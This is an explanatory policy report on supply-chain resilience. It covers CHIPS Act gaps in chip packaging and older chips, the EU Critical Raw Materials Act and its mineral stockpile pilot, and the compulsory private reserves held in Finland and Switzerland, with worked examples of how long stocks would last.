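Much of the work of making advanced chips still happens abroad, as with Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which are used in AI data centres. Each processor starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. TSMC's plant in Arizona uses light to print the circuits on the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this step, and the light-sensitive coatings, called photoresists, come mainly from Japan.

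TSMC then ships the chips to Taiwan, where it still packages every Blackwell chip made in Arizona, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. To package them, workers and machines mount the processor and stacks of fast memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon that connects them, then fix the assembly to a base and test it (Tom's Hardware, *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*).

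| Step | Where it happens now | American source |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Already in place |
| Silicon wafer | Mostly abroad | Subsidised plants in Texas and Missouri |
| Printing the circuits | Arizona, with Dutch machines and mainly Japanese photoresists | No American maker of the machines |
| Fast memory | Mostly South Korea | Micron is building memory plants, one of them in New York due in 2030 |
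| Interposer | Taiwan | GlobalFoundries in New York, from the first half of 2028 |
| Assembly and testing | Taiwan | Arizona: Amkor from 2028, TSMC from 2029 |

The Arizona dates come from The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*. They may slip again, since Amkor originally planned to start in 2027.

CHIPS money also supports several smaller parts of the supply chain. A plant in New York will make the first American dry vacuum pumps for chip factories, and another there makes glass for the mirrors and lenses used to print circuits. Commerce has also given the company xLight $150 million to develop a new light source for the most advanced printing machines. If it works, it would replace only the existing light source, and chipmakers would still need the rest of each machine.

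### What a 20 per cent share would be worth

The U.S. Department of Commerce estimates that the United States will make 20 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced processors, by 2030, up from none in 2022. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, gave this figure when the department had announced only three awards, all to companies making less advanced chips, so it was a forecast of what future awards might achieve.

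The forecast will come true only if the plants open on time and win enough orders to fill their lines, and if foreign chipmakers expand no faster than expected. Suppose the United States makes 20 of every 100 such chips in 2030. If extra output from foreign factories raises the world total to 125, the American share falls to 16 per cent. Intel's delay in Ohio makes the target harder to reach, while TSMC's expansion makes it easier.

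The estimate also counts chips whose circuits are printed in the United States, wherever they are finished. The step with the least capacity limits the output of finished chips, as in the supply chains modelled by Hur and colleagues. If Taiwan stopped all shipments in 2027, TSMC could keep printing Blackwell chips in Arizona but would have nowhere in the country to package them. Intel already offers advanced packaging in the United States, but interposers are custom-made for each processor, so moving the work to Intel would probably require redesign and new tests. In the first months, the new plants might replace almost none of the lost AI processors.

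By 2030 domestic plants could meet much more of the American need for leading-edge chips. If American buyers needed half of the world's supply, and the United States made 20 per cent and exported none, the plants could meet 40 per cent of that need. This assumes that packaging plants have opened on schedule and that memory, photoresists and spare parts for the printing machines still arrive from abroad.

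A new chip plant takes two to five years to start, so building one after a cut-off would not help at first. A buyer that uses 100 chips a day and loses all foreign supply for two years would need 73,000 in store if there were no domestic production, or 43,800 if domestic plants supplied 40 a day. Few companies would store that many advanced processors, because they are expensive and soon out of date.

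### Nexperia and the chips that cost a few cents

In October 2025 a shortage of simple chips stopped car production. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each, and a car can contain hundreds of them. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of important company decisions because it feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

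Nexperia prints most of its chips in Europe, but it sent about 70 per cent of them to China for packaging. European carmakers therefore lost much of their supply even though the European plants were working. Supplies of Blackwell processors from Arizona would be disrupted in the same way if Taiwan stopped packaging them.

The European carmakers' association ACEA warned that stocks would last only a few weeks, while approving replacement parts and increasing their production would take several months. The carmakers' time to survive was thus much shorter than their time to recover. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after the ban. Most European car plants kept running, and China began to allow exports again in November under a political settlement, which ended the shortage before most carmakers ran out.

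A larger stock would have been cheap. If a car needs 500 such chips at 3 cents each, a factory that builds 1,000 cars a day could store enough for 180 days of production for $2.7 million, the price of 90 cars at $30,000 each. The factory would have to store many different types, and a redesign could make some of them useless. But simple chips keep for years and stay in production for a long time, so they are much better suited to stockpiling than AI processors are.

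The CHIPS Act has done less for older chips than for advanced ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 59 per cent of the award money went to projects for leading-edge processors, 20 per cent to leading-edge memory and 10 per cent to older and current-generation chips. Microchip Technology, which makes older chips, signed a preliminary agreement for $162 million in January 2024 and still had no final award in June 2026. TSMC and other large manufacturers plan to make fewer older chips because advanced ones are in high demand. Since the programme relies on customers to keep plants open, it offers little protection for low-profit products.

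In October 2026 Commerce let GlobalFoundries move up to $955 million of its award to packaging and to specialised chips for data centres and communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*. Under a separate agreement the government will take a stake of about 4 per cent in the company. Japan is to finance two new plants at the company's New York site, the first due in 2029.

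### Cost, Intel and the missing steps

Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Pollard and Brown (2026) argue in *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* that the programme is expensive and badly designed. They put its cost at $280 billion, but that includes research and other programmes that the wider law only authorised. The money for plants is $39 billion, plus the tax credit.

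Their point about controls is stronger. A company may not spend CHIPS money on buying back its own shares, but the grant can free other money for buybacks. GlobalFoundries, which won up to $1.5 billion, announced $500 million of share purchases in 2026. Defenders can reply that Commerce reimburses companies only for milestones they have already met, so the public gets a building or a production line for its money. That defense fails if the company would have built the plant anyway.

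It is hard to establish whether companies would have built these plants without subsidies. TSMC began building in Arizona before the CHIPS Act existed, but companies may have made early plans because they expected subsidies. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper which found that chipmakers began hiring in anticipation as early as June 2021. Samsung and TSMC both delayed plants while they waited for awards, and TSMC named uncertainty about the money as one reason. These delays suggest that the grants affected when some plants were built, even if AI demand has since become more important.

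Intel received about a quarter of all the grants, although it had laid off 15,000 people in 2024 and was struggling to find customers for its factories. Pollard and Brown also object that it has packaging plants in China, where it earned 27 per cent of its revenue in 2023. Critics of the share deal fear that the government, as a part-owner of Intel, will favour it over better chipmakers.

Supporters answer that Intel is the American company most able to compete with TSMC, and that the stake discourages it from selling its factories. If Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, the government may buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share. The stake was also worth $44.6 billion in July 2026, five times its value at the time of the deal. But a higher share price doesn't ensure that Intel finishes its Ohio plant, and when Commerce dropped the milestones, it gave up its power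 to withhold money until Intel did.

Defenders of the act see the production steps still done abroad as a reason to complete the supply chain at home, and they can point out that a plant in Arizona already makes processors of a kind that no American plant made in 2022. Their case doesn't depend on the country becoming self-sufficient, because if production is spread across more countries, an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would stop less of it.

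Further progress may need more public money. The CHIPS Act provided funds for plants only through fiscal year 2026, and unless Congress extends the tax credit, companies that start building after 2026 won't receive it.

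## The EU Critical Raw Materials Act and mineral stockpiles

The European Union imports most of the metals and minerals that go into its batteries, magnets and aircraft, and it relies almost entirely on one country for several of them. China supplies 97 per cent of its magnesium, and Türkiye supplies 99 per cent of its boron. The EU adopted the Critical Raw Materials Act in 2024 to reduce this dependence by 2030. The Act sets targets for mining, refining and recycling, speeds up permits and requires large manufacturers to examine their supply chains, but it doesn't require anyone to stockpile metal. The EU did not choose the ports for its first joint stockpile until late 2026.

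### Which parts of the Act are binding

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1252* (2024) lists 34 critical materials, most of which score above set thresholds for supply risk and economic importance. It also lists 17 of them as "strategic", because green, digital, defence or aerospace technologies need them, demand is likely to grow, and production is hard to increase. The regulation's targets and most of its duties apply only to these 17.

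| Instrument | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity targets for 2030 | EU capacity to mine 10%, process 40% and recycle 25% of its yearly consumption | No |
| Limit on any one outside country | At most 65% of EU consumption of each strategic material by 2030 | No |
| Permits for strategic projects | A decision within 27 months for mines, 15 for processing and recycling plants | Yes, but appeals don't count towards the limit |
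| Stress tests | A test of each material's supply chain at least every three years | Yes, for the Commission |
| Company risk assessments | A study of suppliers and weak points at least every three years | Yes, as far as the information is available |
| Reports on public stocks | Amounts, purity and release rules | Yes, for member states, except where defence or national security is at risk |
| Joint purchasing | A platform on which companies can pool their orders | Voluntary for companies |

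The production targets measure capacity, which the Act defines as the most a plant could make in a year. A smelter that stands idle because electricity is expensive still counts towards the targets. Even within the 65 per cent limit, a single country could cut off almost two-thirds of the supply.

The duty applies to companies with more than 500 employees and a turnover above €150 million that use strategic materials to make products such as batteries, aircraft, drones or advanced chips. They must find out where their materials come from and what could interrupt the supply. If they discover a serious weakness, they must make efforts to reduce it, for instance by looking into other suppliers or substitutes. Telling the board of directors is optional unless a member state requires it. The duty does not require companies to hold a minimum stock of these materials.

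### Where the targets came from

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the policy in *Critical raw materials for the energy transition* (Special Report 04/2026). The report covers the European Commission's work up to October 2025 and focuses on the energy transition, which needs 26 of the 34 critical materials. The auditors read the Commission's internal files, surveyed all member states, interviewed officials in Germany and Sweden, and analysed 19 of the projects that the Commission had selected as strategic.

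They found no justification for any of the Act's targets, whether in the Act itself, the impact assessment that preceded it, or any other public or internal Commission document. They also estimated how much capacity the EU had when it set the targets.

| Stage | Starting capacity, share of EU consumption | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 8% | 10% |
| Processing | about 24% | 40% |
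| Recycling | about 12% | 25% |

The mining target was thus only two percentage points above the starting level. Each target covers all the strategic materials together, and the Act has no method for weighting them. If the EU used 99 tonnes of copper and one tonne of gallium, and refined 40 tonnes of copper but no gallium, it would process 40 per cent of its consumption by weight, but the average of the two materials' percentages would be about 20 per cent.

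The starting figures match a simple average that weights every material equally. In processing, cobalt was at 92 per cent and copper at 72, while gallium, lithium, magnesium, graphite, titanium and the rare earths used in magnets were at zero. On this measure, the EU could reach its 40 per cent target without processing any of those six if the other eleven averaged 62 per cent. The Act also calls for a significant increase for each material, but sets no figure for it.

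The data behind the lists are also weak. The 2023 assessment used figures from 2016 to 2020, and some trade codes group several rare earths together, so officials can't tell how much of each one the EU imports. The EU lists omit tellurium and indium, which matter for the energy transition. Of the six other countries the auditors checked, five list tellurium and all six list indium.

### Slow mines and closing smelters

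Opening a mine takes far longer than the 27 months the Act allows for a permit. The European Court of Auditors cites a study in which 127 mines worldwide took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production. In the EU, a project typically takes 10 to 15 years and sometimes 20. A mine on a deposit discovered in 2024, when the Act took effect, would therefore probably open between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the permit limit would remove one cause of delay, but by November 2025 only 16 of the 27 member states had set up the single offices meant to handle applications.

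Processing plants are quicker to build than mines, but the EU has been losing them. Between 2019 and 2023 it lost about half its capacity to make primary aluminium, and high electricity prices make smelting and refining more expensive there than elsewhere. The auditors were unsure whether processing capacity would recover. They describe a vicious circle in which nobody finances a refinery without a secure supply of ore, and without refineries there is less reason to secure the ore.

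Attempts to find other foreign suppliers had produced no tangible results. The EU had signed 14 raw-material partnerships by June 2025. From 2020 to 2024, imports from the partner countries fell for 13 of the materials relevant to the energy transition, rose for another 13 and stayed level for one. These totals are a rough test of the partnerships, because some of the increases began from almost nothing and 2020 was a pandemic year. The Commission has pointed to Kazakhstan, whose deliveries rose from 32,000 to 674,000 tonnes over a period it gives as 2000 to 2024. The first partnership dates from 2021, so that comparison can't show what the partnerships achieved.

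The strategic projects are unlikely to change much by 2030. Of the 19 in the sample, six were due to reach full capacity only after that year, and most were still at the feasibility stage. The three most advanced would probably have gone ahead without the label. The label brings faster permits but no EU money under the Act, and one company filed for bankruptcy after its project was selected. In October 2026 the Commission added another 46 projects from 102 applications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU critical raw materials drive may hit ambitious 2030 benchmarks* (2026). Nineteen of the new projects are for recycling alone and only eight for mining alone. That mix may help the EU sooner, since recycling doesn't require finding and developing a deposit.

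In its formal reply, the European Commission (2026) accepted every recommendation except part of one, on making it easier to import waste for recycling. It also conceded that some projects may not fully deliver by 2030. It was more defensive in public, where its spokesperson objected that the audit dealt only with clean energy and relied mostly on data from before the Act took effect, according to CE Report's *European Commission outlines plans for strategic raw materials*. Both points are fair, and because of the second, the audit can't show whether the Act is working. But the age of the data doesn't affect the finding that nobody wrote down why the targets were set at 10, 40 and 25 per cent.

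### Rules for stocks that nobody has to hold

The Act has two articles on strategic stocks. Member states must report any stocks they have, in tonnes and as a share of national consumption, along with the purity and chemical form. The Commission must then set a safe level for each material. It can advise a government to store more or to make its stock available to other countries. When it does, it must pay particular attention to companies' incentives to build their own stocks, which a public reserve can weaken. Governments can decline the advice, and the second article rules out any obligation on member states "to hold or release strategic stocks".

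Like the 90-day rule for oil, the Act measures the safe level in days of average net imports, but for metals the level is only a benchmark. Again, how long a stock lasts depends on the share of supply that stops. Suppose the EU imports all of a metal and stores 60 days' worth. If a country that supplies 65 per cent stops exporting, the stock lasts 92 days. If the country supplies 97 per cent, as China does with magnesium, the stock lasts 62 days.

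The required detail about chemical form matters because a plant can use a metal only in certain forms. Rare-earth ore goes through separation, metal-making and magnet-making before it reaches a motor factory, and companies outside the EU, mostly in China, do all of the EU's rare-earth processing. The EU would therefore have to send a reserve of ore for processing to the country whose export ban the reserve was meant to protect against. Finished magnets avoid that problem, but they come in many shapes and grades, and a redesigned motor may need a different one.

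### China's export licences in 2025

European manufacturers discovered how little stock they held when China added seven rare earths to its export control list in April 2025. Exporters then needed a licence for each of these materials, which are used in permanent magnets for wind turbines, cars and many other machines. The European Chamber of Commerce in China collected figures from 22 European companies between August and early September. According to the European Court of Auditors, Chinese officials had approved 19 of the companies' 141 applications, or 13 per cent, and the companies were still waiting for decisions on another 121 that they considered urgent.

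These numbers may overstate the interruption, because companies in difficulty are more likely to answer such a survey and one licence can cover a much larger shipment than another. But if a factory had received 13 per cent of its normal supply, a stock equal to 30 days of normal use would have lasted about 35 days. A company that had applied in April and was still waiting in early September would have needed nearly five months' worth of stock.

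Many companies had much smaller stocks. According to the European Commission's *RESourceEU Action Plan* (2025), many buy critical materials only when they need them. They lack storage space and finance, and worry that specifications will change while the material is in storage. China's licences also made stockpiling harder, since a company that can't get enough metal for this month's production can't set any aside for next year, so companies need to build stocks before restrictions start.

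Stockpiling magnets need not have been prohibitively expensive. If a car contains 2 kilograms of magnets at €60 a kilogram, a factory that makes 1,000 cars a day could store 150 days' supply for €18 million, the price of 600 cars at €30,000 each. These figures are illustrative, but a stopped assembly line would cost far more.

In June 2025 the Commission opened an online portal where companies could report delayed applications, and it passed the urgent ones on to the Chinese authorities. This may have sped up some applications, but China still decided whether to approve them. On 9 October China announced much broader controls, which extended to industrial and defence products made in other countries if they contained certain Chinese materials. It then suspended these new controls for one year.

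The earlier licensing stayed in force. In December 2025 European makers of cars, machinery and medical devices were still waiting for magnets, often without knowing when they would get a decision. They also had to give the Chinese authorities sensitive business information. Officials refuse applications for military uses by default. The Commission warned that the delays could stop production lines and eventually close plants for good.

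The suspension gave buyers until the autumn of 2026 to prepare for the broader controls, but China tightened its control over supply in the meantime. From 15 June 2026, new rules allow its government to set total output for certain strategic minerals and decide which companies may mine them, according to Investing News Network's *EU's First Joint Mineral Stockpile Targets China's Dominance* (2026). China is also building up its own mineral reserves faster. A country that can restrict mining as well as exports could leave foreign buyers short of minerals even after it relaxes its export licences.

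### What RESourceEU has added

The Commission presented the RESourceEU plan in December 2025, eight months after the licensing began. In a policy brief for the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, Leichthammer (2025) judges that the Act had largely failed to achieve its aims, and welcomes the plan's focus on a few supply chains instead of new targets. The Commission wants to raise €3 billion of EU money within a year, mainly for projects that can start by 2029. It estimates that these projects could cut the EU's dependence on any single country by 30 to 50 per cent for battery, rare-earth and defence materials. But the estimate is based on companies' announced capacities, and the audit gives good reason to expect some of those projects to be late.

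The money is meant to overcome a price gap. Making permanent magnets in the EU can cost three times as much as elsewhere, so manufacturers that use them hesitate to sign the long-term purchase contracts that a new plant needs to get a loan. The Commission has proposed changing the Act so that it could order large companies to diversify their supplies if they ignored a serious weakness. It also wants to keep magnet scrap in the EU, where plants recycle less than 1 per cent of rare earths. It expects recyclers to help produce 3,800 tonnes of magnets a year, about a fifth of present demand, if they have enough scrap and the right incentives.

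The plan included a pilot stockpile, due to start in early 2026. Its progress since then has been slow:

- In December 2025, officials agreed that France would work on financing, Germany on buying the materials and Italy on storage, according to Reuters' *Italy, France and Germany to lead EU critical materials stockpiling plan* (2026). One person involved complained of many working groups and little action.
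- By May 2026, ten countries were taking part in the planning. They had put tungsten, rare earths and gallium on a shortlist, with magnesium likely to follow.
- On 20 November 2026, the Dutch government announced that Rotterdam and the Italian port of Porto Marghera would host the pilot.

The partners in the stockpiling pilot have yet to set up their network for storing, processing and distributing critical raw materials, according to the Dutch announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Pilot voorraadvorming kritieke grondstoffen in havens Rotterdam en Porto Marghera* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Mining Digital's *What Europe's Minerals Stockpile Means for Mining*, which reported in mid-2026 that the pilot was already operating. The Commission is providing €14 million. The Dutch partners include a bank, a warehouse company and COVA, the agency that holds the country's emergency oil stocks and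 so has experience buying, storing and releasing a reserve.

By a rough calculation, the pilot's €14 million budget would cover only nine days of EU demand for neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in strong magnets. At $110 a kilogram, the money would buy about 140 tonnes. The Commission's recycling figures imply that the EU uses about 19,000 tonnes of magnets a year. If the two metals make up 30 per cent of a magnet's weight, the EU needs nearly 16 tonnes of them a day. Some of the budget also has to pay for logistics, so the actual stock would be smaller. Officials can use the pilot to learn how to run a stock, but it is too small to protect manufacturers yet.

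A larger stock is supposed to come from a new European Critical Raw Materials Centre, which would gather market information, invest in projects, buy materials jointly and build reserves. The Commission planned to open the Centre in 2026 and propose a separate law giving it full powers, but has since dropped that law, so the Centre now depends on amendments to the Act. The European Parliament backed a version of these amendments on 20 October by 470 votes to 83, with 108 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push export controls, €2b centre to secure critical resources*. Parliament wants the Centre to be an independent agency with a €2 billion fund from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Negotiations with the member states had not yet begun, and some governments have had reservations.

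Under an emergency law that took effect in May 2026, the Commission can also ask companies how much stock they hold, buy goods jointly and coordinate the distribution of stocks during a declared crisis. These powers would help to share out the available metal, but they can't make up for the lack of a reserve.

### What the EU is copying from Japan and the United States

The Commission modelled the Centre on JOGMEC, a Japanese state organisation responsible for a stable and affordable supply of metals and energy. The model appeals because one body can handle both investment and supply security, which in the EU are split among several Commission departments and 27 governments. The Commission says that Japan, the United States and South Korea have made significant efforts to stockpile critical materials, while the EU has no permanent system for managing stocks and releasing them fairly among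 its members.

The United States has put more public money behind individual suppliers. Its Defense Department paid $400 million for a 15 per cent stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and lent it another $150 million, according to *ΕΕ: Εξετάζει συμμετοχές σε εταιρείες κρίσιμων πρώτων υλών* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The stake cost about 25 times as much as the EU's pilot stockpile. The department also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price falls to $70, the government pays the other $40, which protects the producer from being undercut by cheap Chinese metal.

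The United States has Project Vault, a stockpile for civilian industry. Evertiq's *Italy, France and Germany push EU towards critical minerals stockpiling* (2026) describes it as a large programme with federal financing, and reports that producers in allied countries such as Australia already expect to sell more of their output through similar arrangements. The EU may then be bidding against the United States for the same non-Chinese metal. Bernd Schäfer, head of the industry body EIT RawMaterials, has warned that Europe could replace its dependence on China with a growing dependence on the United States.

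The EU has not published rules for releasing or refilling its stock. The Act gives the EU a lot of freedom because, unlike the rules for joint oil releases, it treats an unusually large price rise, and not only a physical shortage, as a supply disruption. A low threshold for releases would help manufacturers more often, but it could empty the reserve before supplies are actually cut off. It could also discourage investors in new mines, who count on high prices in some years to make up for low ones in others.

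### How much time a mineral stock can buy

In *The Case for Setting Up an EU Critical Minerals Stockpile*, Demarais and Gros argue that storing metal is faster and cheaper than the alternatives. New European mines will open only in the 2040s, there is little recycling, and deals with other mining countries don't help much while Chinese companies process around 90 per cent of these metals. They suggest buying when Chinese producers flood the market and selling at a profit when China restricts exports.

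The argument about speed is convincing, but the profit depends on timing. A government that starts buying after the controls have begun pays the high price and competes with its own manufacturers. If the EU built up 60 days of imports over one year, its purchases would rise by about 16 per cent. While China requires licences, exporters would need approval for the extra metal, and Chinese officials would have little reason to help the EU become less dependent on China. The year-long suspension of the broader controls was a better time to buy, but the EU spent most of it choosing materials and ports.

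A stock also can't last until a new mine opens. If the EU lost 65 per cent of its supply of a metal and needed five years to replace it, it would have to store more than three years' consumption. For a mine that takes 15 years to open, it would need almost ten years' consumption. No government is planning reserves on that scale. A stock of a few months is enough only if the exporter relents, negotiators reach a settlement or manufacturers switch to another material before it runs out.

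Demarais and Gros think a long ban is unlikely because it would hurt China too. If they are right, a few months' supply of metal would cover most of the risk, and the EU could stockpile it long before its new mines open. In a longer ban, the EU would need refineries and recycling plants that were already running when the stockpile ran out. Wind turbine makers could also switch to generators with fewer magnets or none, but they would have to design and test them before the ban began.

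## Finland and Switzerland: reserves held by private firms under law

Finland and Switzerland have required companies to hold reserves for decades, whereas the EU's minerals law does not require anyone to hold a stock. The two countries' systems cover much of what an economy needs to keep going, including fuel, food, farm supplies and medicines. In Switzerland, the companies own the goods and recover the cost from their customers. Finland combines company stocks with large state-owned reserves.

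### Finland's targets and the fund behind them

The National Emergency Supply Agency runs Finland's state reserves and helps companies prepare for crises. Its *Funding* page describes a fund of about €2 billion, most of it held as stored goods. Energy users finance the fund by paying a stockpile fee.

The Finnish government sets stock targets in a decision that guides public bodies but isn't legally binding (Valtioneuvosto, 2024). Fuel stocks should cover at least five months of the country's needs in a crisis, and the state should hold at least six months' worth of the grain that people normally eat. Separately, the law requires importers of coal, oil and gas to hold stocks. For crude oil and oil products, they must store two months' worth of the previous year's average net imports, according to the IEA's *Compulsory Stockholding of Imported Fuels* (2025). They may keep up to 30 per cent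 of this stock abroad.

If government rationing cut fuel use by a fifth, the target of five months of crisis needs would equal four months of normal use. For oil, the importers' stocks would cover roughly half of that, and the state would have to store the rest.

Finland's government considers it unrealistic to store finished food on a large scale, because the volumes are too big and much of it spoils. The country therefore stores grain, seed and protein for animal feed, and depends on its mills and food factories staying in operation.

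A 2008 act covers medicines. As passed, it required manufacturers and importers to hold three to ten months' normal consumption, depending on the drug. The 2024 decision called for reforming it. Finland also pays for substitutes and extra capacity. Examples from the National Emergency Supply Agency (2025) include a coal plant at Meri-Pori, a floating terminal for liquefied gas and a network of shops meant to stay open in a disruption.

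### Industry pools

Finnish companies prepare together in "pools" of firms from one industry, public authorities and voluntary organisations. Each pool writes a general preparedness plan for its industry and helps its members with their own plans. The agency combines the results into a national overview.

The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* reports more than 50 current projects, including studies, training and exercises, which involve thousands of people. The main lesson so far is how much industries depend on one another. Nearly every way of producing heat in Finland needs electricity, for example, so a heating plant with a full fuel store may still stop in a power cut.

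In the review, Topi Manner credits this cooperation with the quick start of repairs after shipping routes and undersea links became a security concern and submarine cables were severed. He chairs the National Emergency Supply Council and runs the telecoms company Elisa, so he is hardly neutral.

Cooperation also depends on who owns the companies. Many critical firms in Finland are multinationals or have foreign owners. The government wants the state to keep majority control of the companies that run the national power grid and the gas transmission network.

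### A shrinking fee and the reform of 2026

The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that yearly revenue from the stockpile fee, adjusted for inflation, had almost halved since the early 2000s and no longer covered even the cost of storage. The fund had little cash because most of its assets were goods in warehouses.

The agency also used the fund to pay for critical tasks that ministries had failed to budget for, and for the salaries of officials at the national cyber security centre. The auditors also criticised the government for setting targets without estimating their cost or deciding which come first if money runs short.

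A law that took effect on 1 April 2026 raised the fee, which had come mainly from fossil fuels, and moved most of it to electricity. The agency expects revenue of about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027, or roughly €12 and €16 for each of Finland's 5.6 million residents. If the 2026 figure is close to the level the auditors described, the increase would restore about 70 per cent of the purchasing power the fee had in the early 2000s. The state budget now pays the agency's running costs of about €25 million a year, and the fund can borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission.

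The law also turned the agency into an ordinary government body, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). The auditors had complained that its chief executive held too much power and its board neglected risk management. The board no longer exists, and a steering group from several ministries is to help oversee the agency. Whether that is an improvement will depend on how closely the ministries look at the risks.

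### How a Swiss compulsory stock works

Swiss law makes the private sector responsible for supply. The government steps in during a severe shortage, which the National Economic Supply Act (2016) defines as an extreme risk of immediate, major economic damage or a considerable disruption of supply. The Federal Office for National Economic Supply (Bundesamt für wirtschaftliche Landesversorgung) manages the system.

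A Swiss food importer needs a general import licence, and a company that imports more than a set minimum has to sign a compulsory-stock contract with the Federal Office for National Economic Supply. The company then buys and owns the goods. The government can guarantee a bank loan for them, which lowers the interest rate, and it allows extra tax write-offs, according to the office's *Funding of compulsory stocks*. About 260 companies hold such stocks.

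Each industry has a guarantee fund that covers the holders' storage costs, interest and losses from falling prices. Food importers pay into theirs at the border, while suppliers of medicines and fertiliser pay when they first put a product on the Swiss market. If a company stores 1,000 tonnes of rice bought at CHF 900 a tonne and the price drops to CHF 700, its stock loses CHF 200,000 in value. Without the fund, a competitor with no stock would gain an advantage.

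The *National Economic Supply Act (2016)* bars the funds from charging for home-grown food. If a fund runs short of money, its managers must first try to make up the shortfall themselves, and the federal government takes over costs only if they can't.

The company holds reserves of the same goods it trades in, so it can rotate them through ordinary sales. If it sells 1,000 tonnes of rice a month and must always hold 4,000, each tonne spends about four months in the warehouse.

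The Swiss system cost CHF 137.2 million in 2025, or around CHF 15 for each of the country's roughly 9.1 million residents, according to the Bundesamt für wirtschaftliche Landesversorgung's *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026). Oil accounted for CHF 61.7 million, food for CHF 61.4 million and medicines for only CHF 2.3 million. The goods were worth between CHF 2.6 billion and CHF 3.2 billion at the end of each year from 2023 to 2025, so the 2025 cost was between 4.2 and 5.3 per cent of their value.

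### How much Switzerland holds

For most goods, the office bases the target on average demand over the past three years. The last column of the table shows the stocks at the end of 2025 in months of cover.

| Good | Target (months) | Stock as share of target | Actual cover (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Rice | 4 | 103% | 4.1 |
| Edible oils and fats | 4 | 94% | 3.7 |
| Bread wheat | 4 | 115% | 4.6 |
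| Petrol | 4.5 | 104% | 4.7 |
| Diesel | 4.5 | 103% | 4.7 |
| Heating oil | 4.5 | 143% | 6.4 |
| Jet fuel | 3 | 74% | 2.2 |
| Anti-infectives for people | 3 | 107% | 3.2 |
| Vaccines | 4 | 96% | 3.9 |
| Non-specific immunoglobulins | 2 | 15% | 0.3 |

The office considers the deviations in fuel normal because companies need time to adjust such large volumes. Jet fuel is the only oil product whose sales aren't falling, so its stock may well lag behind sales.

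Swiss companies also hold 211,300 tonnes of wheat that can serve as animal feed or human food. If people ate all of it, Switzerland would have almost 11 months of bread wheat instead of 4.6, though farmers would need other feed. The reserve for natural gas consists of heating oil, which helps only customers whose equipment can burn either fuel.

### When companies needed the stocks

Persistent supply problems have led Swiss companies to draw repeatedly on their reserves of vaccines and ready-to-use anti-infectives, such as antibiotics. At the end of 2025, stocks of anti-infectives for humans were still above target, while vaccine stocks were 4 per cent below target and stocks of veterinary anti-infectives were 10 per cent below. These totals can hide shortages of individual drugs.

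Deliveries of immunoglobulins, antibodies obtained from donated blood plasma, were so unreliable that the office suspended the duty to store the non-specific kind until the end of 2025. Only 58 of the required 375 kilograms remained, enough for about nine days. Enforcing the duty during the shortage would have diverted medicine from patients to storage. The duty has applied again since early 2026, and rebuilding the stock within a year would raise Swiss purchases by about 14 per cent.

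The oil crisis of 2026 put less strain on the Swiss system than on Finland's. Finland promised 1.8 million barrels to the joint release in March, but Switzerland doesn't appear in the IEA's list of contributions. On 11 May the Bundesamt für wirtschaftliche Landesversorgung (2026) still described a release of compulsory stocks as something the government could order if necessary. Neither country's experience so far shows how its fuel stocks would perform if imports stopped for months.

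### Who checks the warehouses

Industry organisations do most of the inspections in Switzerland. In 2025 they carried out 806, and the federal office 26. Together they found 19 breaches, about one for every 44 inspections, down from 29 breaches in 2023. The office reviews the organisations' records every year and decides on all penalties.

The low number of breaches is encouraging, but the organisations are checking their own industries. The Swiss federal audit office (Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle) also doubts that the government would act firmly if a company failed in a crisis. Its *Digitale Transformation* (2025) found that the supply office had never used its powers to seize goods, withdraw permits or carry out a company's duties itself. The supply office may not have needed to, but it also hadn't decided when it would use them.

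The auditors found that the supply office had lacked an up-to-date strategy since 2018 and that the division of tasks between it and other federal bodies was still unclear. It could assign supply tasks to 15 of those bodies, but had done so only once in recent years. A new full-time head took over in October 2025 and is to write the new strategy.

About 250 managers and officials from companies and local government help run the Swiss system part-time. They know their industries, but they also see confidential supply data that could help their own firms or move share prices. After an incident in 2018, the office introduced confidentiality agreements and training. Finland's pools need similar safeguards because competitors belong to the same pools.

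### Company stocks or a state warehouse?

When companies hold the reserves, the expense moves from the state budget to customers, who pay it through higher prices. The main hidden cost of a state reserve is the money tied up in goods. At 3 per cent interest, Finland's €2 billion fund would cost €60 million a year, nearly as much as the fee brings in for 2026. Companies can save money by using warehouses and staff they already have. But nobody knows how much Finnish companies spend on preparedness, according to the National Audit Office of Finland, so the total cost of the Finnish system can't be compared with that of the Swiss one.

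Companies are better at keeping goods fresh as long as their ordinary sales are large. American officials found that vendors could not sell some antibiotics quickly enough to rotate a big reserve. For such goods, a state may have to own the stock or pay for it directly, as Switzerland does with 6,000 tonnes of ethanol.

A company can also release its goods quickly through its usual depots. But lifting its duty to store them doesn't force it to sell, as Spain's slow oil release suggests, and any goods it does sell go to whoever normally buys them. A government that owns grain can send it to the mill or region that needs it most.

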